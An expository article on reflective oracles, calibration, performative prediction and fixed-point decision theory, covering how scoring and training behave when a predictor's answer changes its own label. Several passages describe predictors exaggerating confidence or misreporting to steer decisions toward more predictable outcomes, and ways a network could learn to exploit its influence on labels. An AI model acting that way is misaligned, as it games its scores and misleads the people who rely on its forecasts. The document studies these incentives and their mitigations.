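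Fallenstein and colleagues also connect these values to game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If two deterministic programs could each predict the other, the loser would always do better by switching. If each program uses the oracle to find which choice does better, each chooses heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In general, such programs always play a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

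Conversely, any method for finding Nash equilibria can find suitable probabilities for the oracle's answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the questions' programs ask only questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. *Reflective Oracles* shows this by constructing a game in which a main player for each question chooses yes or no. Other players copy the main players' probabilities to supply the independent answers that the programs receive.

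### Computing an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle for all questions. Suppose a program could estimate the oracle's probability of saying yes to within 1/3. Let N be a program that computes this estimate for the question about N itself with p = 0.5, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. N uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer with certainty. The estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a certain yes from a certain no, so N outputs 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. Either way, the oracle's answer about N is wrong, which is a contradiction.

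However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that a program can approach a reflective oracle in the limit. The program puts all questions in a list. At stage k it considers tables of probabilities for the first k answers, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program on the list for k steps to see whether the results contradict the table. It searches for an endless chain of tables that pass, each refining the one before. Such a chain exists because rounding a genuine reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. We can stop the program at any time and read off its current answers, but we cannot tell how close they are to the limit.

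The oracle cannot decide which programs halt, because its definition leaves it some freedom in its answers about programs that may run forever. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must answer yes for p below 0.2 and no for p above 0.5, but it has some freedom between these values. Suppose M instead runs another program and outputs 1 if that program halts. If the program never halts, M outputs nothing, and the oracle may still answer yes.

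The title of the 2016 paper refers to a problem about players who learn to predict one another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. But a player's best strategy tends to fall outside the class of strategies it considers possible for others, because it is more complex than they are. Leike and colleagues found that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle includes all computable strategies and also the best responses to beliefs about the class.

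Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, report that the earlier paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concentrated on players who don't know the game and who act on randomly sampled hypotheses. Their 2025 paper supplies the missing result for known repeated games and extends limit-computable oracles to programs with more than two outputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a practical advantage of such oracles. With them, a version of AIXI, an idealised learning agent, has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time, whereas less has been shown about how to approximate AIXI itself.

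### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

Statisticians found a similar paradox in weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day whether it rained must assign probability 1 to being calibrated. He doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question with a response function that has no fixed point. If the day's forecast is x, the chance of rain is

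f(x) = x + 1/2 for x up to 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x for x above 1/2.

After a forecast of 0.3 the chance of rain is 0.8, and after 0.7 it is 0.3. If the forecaster says 0.3 on infinitely many days, it rains on about 80% of them in the long run. Any other forecast repeated infinitely often is also miscalibrated, because f(x), the chance of rain after a forecast of x, never equals x. Coherence doesn't prevent this, since it only guarantees that the forecaster assigns probability 0 to weather that would make it miscalibrated.

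This example does not work against a forecaster who gives forecasts of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, never repeating one. The chances of rain are then 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so forecasts and frequencies both approach 1/2. In a comment on Oakes's article, Dawid gave a different proof that uses a single sequence instead of random weather. It rains if the day's forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast is off by at least 0.5. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses both Oakes's and Dawid's arguments.

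Each day in this sequence is a probabilistic liar with threshold 0.5. A logical inductor's deterministic prices converge to 0.5 on such liars but still fail this test, because the test treats 0.4999 and 0.5 differently. The opponent needs only the forecaster's program and enough time to run it.

### Randomising restores calibration

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a game in which an opponent picks the sequence at the start and the forecaster picks a method. By Dawid's argument, the opponent wins if the forecaster does not randomise, but a forecaster who does can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired.

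Sergiu Hart's short proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, with a fixed number of days and forecasts restricted to a fine grid. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomisation, could calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the grid, and these forecasts would be nearly calibrated over enough days. Because the forecaster has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, the minimax theorem implies that some randomised method does equally well against all of them.

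This does not specify the method. Foster gave a more constructive proof in 1999, and Carvajal simplified it in *Statistical Calibration* (2009). The following rule works in a similar way.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and each day forecast the midpoint of one of them. Suppose the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 has had 100 days, 33 of them rainy. The upper edge allows 30, so the interval has an excess of 3. If the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 has had 100 days with 29 rainy, it falls short of its lower edge by 1.
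2. If some interval has neither an excess nor a shortfall, forecast that one.
3. Otherwise the lowest interval has an excess, because nothing can fall short of 0, and the highest has a shortfall. So somewhere an interval with an excess lies directly below one with a shortfall.
4. Choose between these two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the other's imbalance. In the example, choose the lower with probability 1/4 and the upper with probability 3/4.

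This works because the expected sum of the squares of all the excesses and shortfalls rises by at most 1 a day, whatever the weather. For example, if it rains, the lower interval's excess grows from 3 to 3.7 with probability 1/4, or the upper interval's shortfall shrinks from 1 to 0.3 with probability 3/4, so the sum rises by 0.49 on average. If it stays dry, the average rise is 0.09. After T days the expected sum is therefore at most T, so a typical imbalance is no larger than the square root of T, which becomes negligible compared with T.

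The calculation assumes that the weather does not depend on the draw. An opponent who saw the draw could choose rain after the lower forecast and sunshine after the upper one. The sum would then rise by 1.69 on average, and by more as the imbalances grew. A forecaster who randomises does no better against such an opponent than a deterministic one.

Under this rule, with k intervals over T days, the imbalances total at most about √(kT), and using midpoints adds at most T/(2k). Choosing k near the cube root of T makes both bounds grow like T^(2/3). Over a million days with 100 intervals, the bounds are 10,000 and 5,000, which together come to 0.015 per day. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant showed in 2021 that no method can bring the exponent of T below about 0.528. Yuval Dagan and colleagues lowered it from 2/3 in 2025, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*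 (2026) continues that work.

A forecaster needs very little randomness to be calibrated. Sham Kakade and Foster showed that a forecaster can compute a deterministic forecast and then round it at random by a tiny amount. If the calibration test uses continuous weights instead of sharp intervals, the forecaster needs no randomness.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a result of this second type for a predictor built on a reflective oracle. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the forecasts of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Kusum's version averages over programs that can consult the oracle. One of these programs copies the predictor's own forecasts but raises them slightly within some range. If 1s occurred more often than forecast in that range, this program would eventually give the observed sequence far more probability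 than the predictor does. That is impossible because, for each program in the average, the predictor always gives a sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the program gives it. The predictor is therefore calibrated under continuous weights on every sequence, and its forecasts on Dawid's sequence must converge to 0.5.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A calibrated forecaster can be uninformative, like the predictor that gives 0.25 to every sentence "n is prime". In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. Forecasting 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days gives an average squared loss of 0, while forecasting 50% every day gives 0.25, but both forecasters are calibrated. The squared loss is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Foster and Vohra's theorem guarantees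 only that the calibration error becomes small.

The theorem also makes calibration weaker evidence of expertise. The rule with the intervals uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not observations of the current weather. If applied to mathematical sentences, it would be calibrated without using their content, as long as the labels did not depend on its random draws.

Kusum's predictor also has a guarantee that does require learning. If a computable rule determines some of the bits, the predictor's probability for the correct value of those bits converges to 1, even if the other bits follow no rule or depend on its forecasts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at this. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, and an opponent chooses the other bits by looking at the predictor's forecasts. The ordinary predictor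 never becomes reliably confident in the repetition, although a normalised version does. In a stream that mixes liars with ordinary arithmetic, Kusum's predictor would therefore learn the arithmetic labels if a computable rule gave them, but no program can compute its forecasts exactly.

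## What training rewards when the prediction changes the label

A trainer who wants a usable predictor scores its answers and adjusts it to improve the score. Under a proper scoring rule such as the squared loss, this rewards accurate probabilities, but only if the answers don't affect the labels. If they do, an answer p has expected squared loss

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

where f(p) is the probability of label 1 after the answer p. The first term measures how inaccurate the answer is, and the second measures how unpredictable the label is. In ordinary forecasting the predictor cannot change the second term. Here it can, by choosing an answer that makes the label easier to predict.

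### A confident answer can beat an accurate one

Suppose someone draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 after the predictor has answered. The sentence is "r is below 0.3 plus half the probability the predictor assigned to this sentence". If the predictor answers p, the sentence is true with probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6.

| Answer p | Probability of label 1 | Inaccuracy term | Unpredictability term | Expected loss |
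|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two terms add up to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the loss falls steadily as the answer p rises. The loss is lowest when p = 1, although the sentence is then true with probability only 0.8.

A weaker influence distorts the answer less but doesn't remove the problem. If f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best answer is 0.65, and the true probability is then 0.6125. To see why, we can differentiate the expected loss:

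2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

At a fixed point, the first part is 0, and the second part is 0 only if p is 1/2 or the response function is flat there. At any other fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, a small move in one direction lowers the loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every twice differentiable, strictly proper scoring rule. If nature draws the response function from a suitably smooth random distribution, the probability is 0 that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best answer. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p* but under which a different answer scores better. In their construction, the true probability is the prediction moved slightly towards p*. With p* = 0.6, for instance, f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p turns a prediction of 1 into a true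 probability of 0.96. The loss at 1 is then 0.04, compared with 0.24 at the fixed point.

### The size of the error

Setting the derivative to 0 gives p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2). Since p is at most 1/2 away from 1/2, the best answer is off by at most half the slope of f. The same limit holds if the best answer is 0 or 1. With a slope of 0.1, the error is at most 0.05, and with a slope of 0.5, at most 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues derive this as a special case of a bound for all differentiable proper rules. They also bound the distance from the best answer to the fixed point when the slope never exceeds some s below 1. Under the squared loss, that distance is at most s/(2 − 2s). For s = 0.5 the bound is 0.5, and the distance in the table is 0.4.

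They tested these limits in simulations with linear response functions. With two outcomes, they varied the slope and the fixed point, and found that the worst errors reach the bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 response functions at random and computed the best report for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the reported and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the error a forecaster makes by moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another. The median distance was 0.076. The reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

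The authors conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting. However, they chose the response functions for convenience, not to match any real forecaster's influence. The figures show that the errors aren't always negligible, but not how large they would be in practice.

### Other ways of scoring

With two outcomes, a trainer can make the error as small as desired by changing the scoring rule. We can build any smooth proper score from an increasing function g, and the best answer then satisfies

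p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

To keep the error small, g must grow quickly relative to its size. An exponential function does this, because for g(p) = e^(Kp) the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50 and the response function 0.3 + 0.5p, the prediction with the highest expected score is 0.62, which makes the true probability 0.61.

This guarantee requires a very uneven score. With K = 50, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A network trained on this score might learn to be precise near 2/3 but not near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee is similarly uneven, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions of a given steepness.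 When the steepness is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to it.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* removes the reward for predictability in another way. The trainer estimates the inaccuracy term alone, which requires several outcomes produced independently after the same forecast. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, its estimate for the squared loss reduces to

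(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

whose expected value is exactly (p − f(p))². In the table's example, an answer of 0.6 now has an expected penalty of 0 and an answer of 1 has 0.04, so the accurate answer wins. For a liar about a deterministic predictor, the two labels are always equal and the product is just the squared loss. The method rewards a correct forecast where one exists, but it cannot create one.

The same paper considers asking for a conditional forecast. In its example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 1/2, and the measures then prevent the infections. No single forecast is correct, but the conditional forecast "many infections without measures, few with them" is correct. For a liar with threshold 0.3, the conditional forecast is "true if the answer is below 0.3, and false otherwise", which is correct but only restates the response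 function.

Conditional forecasts create an incentive problem of their own when someone acts on them. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision maker takes the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first option, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody checks the false forecast because the decision maker never takes the first option.

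Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes using two or more forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. Steering the decision maker to a more predictable option raises every forecaster's own score equally, so the subtraction cancels the gain. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer. The training also removed steering that models had already learned, faster than merely taking away the incentive did.

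### Optimal and stable predictions

These scoring problems belong to a wider field called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced its framework for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeated cycle in which a developer optimises a model and its deployment then changes the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls it "outcome performativity" when predictions change the outcomes but not the features the model sees. Sentences about a predictor fit this description, since a prediction can change a sentence's label but not its wording.

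Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. For f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p under the squared loss, the prediction 1 is optimal and 0.6 is stable. With a strictly proper score for a probability forecast, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

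Performative optimality corresponds to Caie's standard for credences, and stability to Campbell-Moore's. Oesterheld and colleagues connect this distinction to two kinds of decision theory. An evidential reasoner treats the choice of forecast as evidence about the outcome and picks the optimal forecast. A causal reasoner who believes the forecast cannot causally affect the outcome can settle only on a fixed point.

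The most familiar way to look for a stable model is retraining. The trainer collects the data the current model produces, fits a new model to them, deploys it and repeats. For a single probability under the squared loss, each round replaces p with f(p). Perdomo and colleagues use Banach's theorem to prove that retraining converges if the data change slowly enough with the model and the loss has suitable curvature. For a single probability, the condition is that the slope of f stays within fixed bounds strictly between −1 and 1.

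The curvature of the loss matters even when the prediction has little influence on the label. If f(p) = 0.55 − 0.1p, retraining under the squared loss quickly approaches 0.5. Under the absolute loss |p − y|, the best answer is 1 if label 1 has probability above 0.5 and 0 if it has probability below 0.5. After an answer of 0, the probability of label 1 is 0.55, so retraining moves to 1. After an answer of 1, it is 0.45, so retraining moves back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar counterexample with another linear loss.

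Their example of a problem with no stable point is in effect the probabilistic liar with threshold 1/2, where retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Response functions that jump are also common outside logic, because people often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the example of doctors who treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites data on public school students in Wisconsin, whose chance of graduating jumps where a model's prediction falls below a cutoff.

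### Following the gradient through the label

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. How the trainer treats the label determines whether this process searches for an optimal prediction or a stable one.

In ordinary supervised training, the trainer obtains a label y and then differentiates (p − y)² with y held fixed. The derivative is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)) over the possible labels. The derivative of the expected loss has a second term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), which describes how the loss changes because the prediction changes the label. Programmers call an instruction to ignore such a dependence a stop-gradient. Reading labels from a file, or from a separate program that checks the sentence, has the same effect without an explicit instruction.

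Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the trainer treats labels as given, a prediction of 0.6 stays at 0.6 on average. If the trainer includes the prediction's effect on the label, the derivative of the expected loss is −0.1 at every prediction, so training raises the prediction until it reaches 1.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, list several training methods that restore the missing part without differentiating the label. One method, the policy gradient, tries randomly varied answers and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Another learns to estimate the score of every possible answer, then gives the answer with the best estimate. Both compare answers by the scores they receive, which include any effect the answer has on the label.

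The liar's response function is flat on either side of the threshold and jumps at the threshold, where it has no derivative. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) is therefore 0 wherever it exists, so a trainer who differentiates through the label gets the same updates as one who treats the label as fixed. A method that compares the scores of different answers accounts for the jump and can find the answer with the smallest loss.

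Treutlein and Hudson prefer training with a stop-gradient when a system's forecasts influence the world, because its forecasts then reflect what it believes, and training doesn't select among several fixed points based on how they affect the score. They add that the safest systems would only predict things they cannot influence.

### When repeated correction settles

Treating the label as given, a trainer who corrects a single probability moves it a fraction η of the way towards the label. On average, the new prediction is

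p + η(f(p) − p).

The step size η is between 0 and 1, with η = 1 giving full retraining. A prediction at a fixed point does not move on average, but this alone does not determine whether a nearby prediction will approach it.

Suppose the prediction is p* + e, where p* is a fixed point and e is a small error. Near p*, f(p* + e) is approximately p* + f′(p*)e. Substituting this into the update gives a new error of about

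(1 − η(1 − f′(p*))) × e.

The error shrinks if the factor in front of e is between −1 and 1. That holds exactly when η(1 − f′) is between 0 and 2. Since η is positive, this means f′ must be below 1 and η(1 − f′) must be below 2.

| Slope f′ at the fixed point | Step size η | Factor | What a small error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | shrinks steadily |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | changes sign and keeps its size |
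| −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | shrinks steadily |
| −30 | 0.1 | −2.1 | changes sign and grows |
| 1.225 | 0.1 | 1.0225 | grows slowly |

The third row shows why smaller steps help with a response such as f(p) = 1 − p, where full retraining alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. In the fourth row, the prediction overshoots the fixed point by more than its original error, and a step size below about 0.065 prevents this. The last row is the middle fixed point of the bank-run example. No step size makes it attracting, because the outcome moves further than the prediction does.

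Oesterheld and colleagues prove a convergence result for any number of outcomes. For the squared score, their condition requires the slope to have an absolute value below 1. With two outcomes this is stricter than necessary, since any negative slope is permitted if the step size is small enough. A continuous response that falls steeply can therefore still have an attracting fixed point, but a steeper fall requires a smaller step size. As the smoothed liar from *FixDT* approaches the real one, the permitted step size approaches 0.

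### The liar under repeated correction

Now suppose the sentence is "the predictor currently gives this sentence a probability below 0.3", and the trainer recomputes its label before every step. The word "currently" matters because a similar sentence about one saved version of the predictor would have a permanent label, which later versions could learn.

With η = 0.1, a label of 0 multiplies the prediction by 0.9, and a label of 1 multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.1. Starting from 0.5, the predictor goes through these steps.

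| Step | Prediction | Label | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0 | 0.295 |
| 6 | 0.295 | 1 | 0.366 |
| 7 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.329 |
| 8 | 0.329 | 0 | 0.296 |
| 9 | 0.296 | 1 | 0.367 |

The prediction falls to the threshold and then keeps crossing it. It approaches a cycle of three values, about 0.299, 0.369 and 0.332, with labels 1, 0 and 0.

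For any threshold c strictly between 0 and 1, the prediction ends up within η of c and stays there. A prediction of at least c moves down to no less than c − ηc, and a prediction below c moves up to less than c + η(1 − c). These limits bound a band of width η, which is 0.27 to 0.37 in the example. A prediction outside the band moves towards it with every step, and once inside, it never leaves. It keeps moving within the band because each step moves it by η times its distance from the label, which is never zero.

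The long-run averages of the label and the prediction are equal. Each step adds η(yₜ − pₜ) to the prediction, where yₜ is the label at step t. If we add up T steps, we get

(average label) − (average prediction) = (final prediction − first prediction)/(ηT).

The numerator is at most 1 in size, so the difference shrinks towards 0 as T grows. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, it is at most 0.01. The argument doesn't use any property of the liar, so it would work for any sequence of labels.

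These averages can differ from the threshold. In the cycle of three, both are 1/3, while the threshold is 0.3. Under full retraining, with η = 1, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1, and both averages are 1/2 whatever the threshold is. Since the prediction stays within η of c, the averages approach c only as the step size approaches 0.

A trainer can also shrink the step size during training. If it is 1 at first, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each prediction is the average of all labels so far. If the predictions start at 0, they are the same fractions as in Campbell-Moore's revision theory for a probability predicate, and they converge to 0.3.

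The predictor is poorly calibrated even though its average prediction equals the average label. In the cycle, the sentence is true whenever the prediction is at its lowest value, 0.299, and false whenever it is 0.332 or 0.369, so the average squared loss is about 0.246. A constant prediction of 1/3, scored against the same labels, would have a loss of 0.222. As the steps shrink, the predictor's loss approaches 0.21, the same as a logical inductor's. Always predicting 0.3 would give a lower loss, but training that treats labels as given cannot keep the prediction there, because the label at 0.3 is 0, which immediately pushes the prediction down.

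Although no single prediction is stable, a random mixture of predictions can be. One example is answering 0.299 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 otherwise. No fixed answer has a noticeably lower average loss against the labels this mixture produces. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* reports that online gradient descent, which updates the model after each new batch of data, finds approximately stable mixtures in general. It may have to deploy many models, and the number guaranteed to be enough grows as a power of the precision required. The paper also derives the existence of such mixtures directly from the minimax theorem, which Hart used for calibration.

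Oesterheld and colleagues set a stricter standard by comparing a predictor with an expert who sees each prediction before forecasting the label. They prove that, for continuous response functions and under some technical conditions, the predictor's average disadvantage goes to zero if and only if its average error does. On the liar sentence, the expert always knows the label and has no loss, so no predictor whose exact answer decides the label can match the expert.

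### Networks with shared weights

The calculations so far assume that the trainer can change one probability without changing others. But a neural network computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so correcting its answer for one sentence also changes its answers for others. To a first approximation, training on sentence A changes the output for sentence B in proportion to the error on A and to how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

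No architecture gives the liar sentence a stable answer, because the contradiction depends only on the network's output for that sentence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability for networks whose data depend on their outputs and not directly on their weights. The liar sentence fits that description, but no network can be stable on it because every output is wrong. Whatever the architecture, training on the liar sentence alone pushes the output down when it is above the threshold and up when it is below, provided the steps are small and the output responds to the weights.

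A network that trains on several sentences together can settle on a stable answer instead of oscillating. Suppose it cannot yet distinguish a liar with threshold 0.3 from a liar with threshold 0.8, and gives both the same answer p. If p is between the thresholds, the first liar is false and the second is true, so the average label is 0.5. Training moves p to 0.5 and keeps it there. Both labels are then constant, and we can't tell from the loss curve that the sentences are paradoxical. Once the network learns to distinguish them, its answer to the first falls towards 0.3 and its answer to the second rises towards 0.8, and each begins to cross its own threshold.

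The equality of averages also changes its meaning. Many classifiers add an adjustable constant, called a bias, to every output before converting it to a probability. Under the logarithmic loss, plain gradient descent changes this constant by the step size times (label − prediction). If the constant stays bounded, the average label over *all* training examples equals the average prediction, by the same sum as before. The averages for a particular sentence can still differ, because the network can compensate with errors on other sentences. Optimisers that rescale each step or shrink the weights during training make even the overall equality approximate.

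The width of the band carries over least well, because it depends on how far one round of training moves the answer, and no single number η measures this for a network. The width also depends on how often the trainer refreshes the labels. If the trainer computes a label once and then takes 50 steps of size 0.1 towards it, the prediction covers about 99.5% of the distance. The answers then swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1, almost as they do under full retraining. A trainer who labels a large file of sentences once per training run should expect these wide swings on liars, even if each gradient step is tiny.

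The convergence theorems of Perdomo and colleagues don't directly apply to neural networks either, because they require the loss to curve upwards sufficiently in every direction as the weights change, and the losses of neural networks generally don't. The condition f′ < 1 still applies to a single output that the trainer can adjust separately, but when outputs share weights, an error on one sentence can cause an error on another, which can then affect the first.

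Finally, a stop-gradient in the code doesn't guarantee that the finished network ignores its effect on labels. Hudson lists four ways in which a network could come to exploit that effect:

- it might search over possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score;
- developers might select among networks by their scores;
- a network trained only on historical data might generalise in this way once it can influence outcomes;
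- developers might train it by some method other than gradient descent.

Selection by score does not require a sophisticated network. Suppose a trainer saves the three versions of the predictor from the cycle and scores each on the labels that its answer produces. Their losses are about 0.49, 0.14 and 0.11, so the trainer keeps the third, which answers 0.332, even though every gradient step treated the label as given. With enough saved versions, this selection approaches the performatively optimal answer of 0.3.

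## Labels that confirm whatever is predicted

Training on a truth-teller settles quickly, whereas training on a liar never settles because every answer makes itself wrong. Suppose the truth-teller is "the predictor currently gives this sentence a probability above 0.5", and the trainer recomputes the label before every step of size 0.1. If the predictor starts at 0.51, the label is 1, and 20 steps raise the prediction to about 0.94. If it starts at 0.5, the label is 0, and 20 steps lower the prediction to about 0.06. In both runs the label never changes and the loss falls towards zero.

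Both predictors end up right about the sentence, and their loss curves look like those of a predictor learning that 91 is not prime. But the trainer can learn from the low loss only which side of 0.5 the predictor started on. An untrained network that answers 0.5 to everything would learn to answer 1 to a truth-teller with a threshold of 0.4 and 0 to one with a threshold of 0.6.

### The starting point decides

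The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues behaves in a similar way, though with probabilities between 0 and 1. If the newspaper forecasts a run with probability p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The slope of f is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small errors shrink near 0.1 and 0.9 but grow near 0.6. The signs of the three factors show that the chance of a run is lower than the forecast between 0.1 and 0.6 and higher than the forecast between 0.6 and 0.9. Correcting the forecast therefore lowers it in the first interval and raises it in the second.

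Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance of a run that the forecast produced.

| Round | Starting from 0.59 | Starting from 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.519 | 0.670 |
| 15 | 0.367 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.858 |

The forecasts start 0.02 apart and end up near different fixed points. Depositors and the bank are the same in both columns.

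A real newspaper sees only whether a run happened, not how likely it was. Suppose it forecasts for many similar banks in turn and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each outcome. If the forecast is 0.61, there is a 39% chance that the next bank has no run, which would take the forecast below 0.6, to 0.549. Luck can therefore outweigh the starting point when the forecast is near the repelling fixed point. Even a forecast of 0.9 would fall to 0.59 after four banks in a row without a run, though the chance of that is only about 1 in 700. Smaller steps make such crossings rarer.

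Hilary Greaves described a borderline case in which Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Here f(p) = p, so every forecast is a fixed point, and none attracts or repels. If someone corrects such a forecast after each outcome, it moves up and down but its expected value stays the same, and in the long run it approaches 0 or 1. The probability that it approaches 1 therefore equals the starting forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0.7 has a 0.7 chance of becoming nearly certain of success and a 0.3 chance of becoming nearly certain of failure.

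### What scoring rules prefer

An accurate forecast p has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p). For the bank this is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecast that keeps most banks open has the same expected loss as one that ruins most of them. Both forecasts are also calibrated. A newspaper that always says 0.9 has a record in which 90% of the banks had runs, and that record does not show that a forecast of 0.1 would have been equally accurate.

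If the newspaper instead picks the forecast with the lowest expected loss, counting the forecast's effect, it would announce that a run is certain. A forecast of 1 is not a fixed point, because it produces a run with probability 0.946, but its expected loss is only 0.054. The best of the low forecasts, about 0.03, has an expected loss of 0.078.

The exponential scoring rules described earlier keep the best forecast close to a fixed point, but they still score some fixed points higher than others. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex function of that forecast, so the lowest or the highest fixed point always scores best. With a score built from g(p) = e^(Kp), the highest one scores best, which for the bank is 0.9. With −e^(−Kp), the lowest one does, which is 0.1. A trainer who picks one of these rules for its accuracy may not notice that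 the choice also selects an outcome for the bank.

Training that treats labels as given doesn't favor any fixed point over another. Which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the initial weights, and the result can be very bad for depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor should choose good fixed points over bad ones, or that its users could consult it only when there is just one fixed point and it is desirable.

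### Choosing a fixed point on purpose

In 2023 Abram Demski set out fixed-point decision theory, in which an agent chooses deliberately among the fixed points. He credits the ideas to Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several others, including himself. An agent in this theory does not start with a single probability distribution. Its belief is a function b that takes each distribution the agent might adopt to the one that would be accurate if it did, much like a response function for all sentences at once. The agent then has to meet two requirements:

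- the distribution p that it adopts must satisfy b(p) = p;
- among the distributions that do, it must adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

An agent that forecasts bank runs and wants to prevent them would forecast a probability of 0.1. It would not forecast 0, though that might seem even more reassuring, because the chance of a run would then be 0.081 and the forecast would be wrong.

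The same rule can cover ordinary actions. Demski imagines a robot whose motor turns on if the robot assigns a probability above 3/4 to the motor turning on. "The motor turns on" is then a truth-teller with threshold 3/4. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, and the robot moves by becoming certain that it will move. The theory therefore needs only parts of the world that respond to the agent's probabilities, not a separate list of actions.

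People may face similar choices. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence, where a person's belief about her own competence is true once she holds it. Someone who thinks she is competent may believe she can improve and so become more competent, while someone who thinks she is incompetent may not try and may get worse.

### Which fixed points an agent can learn

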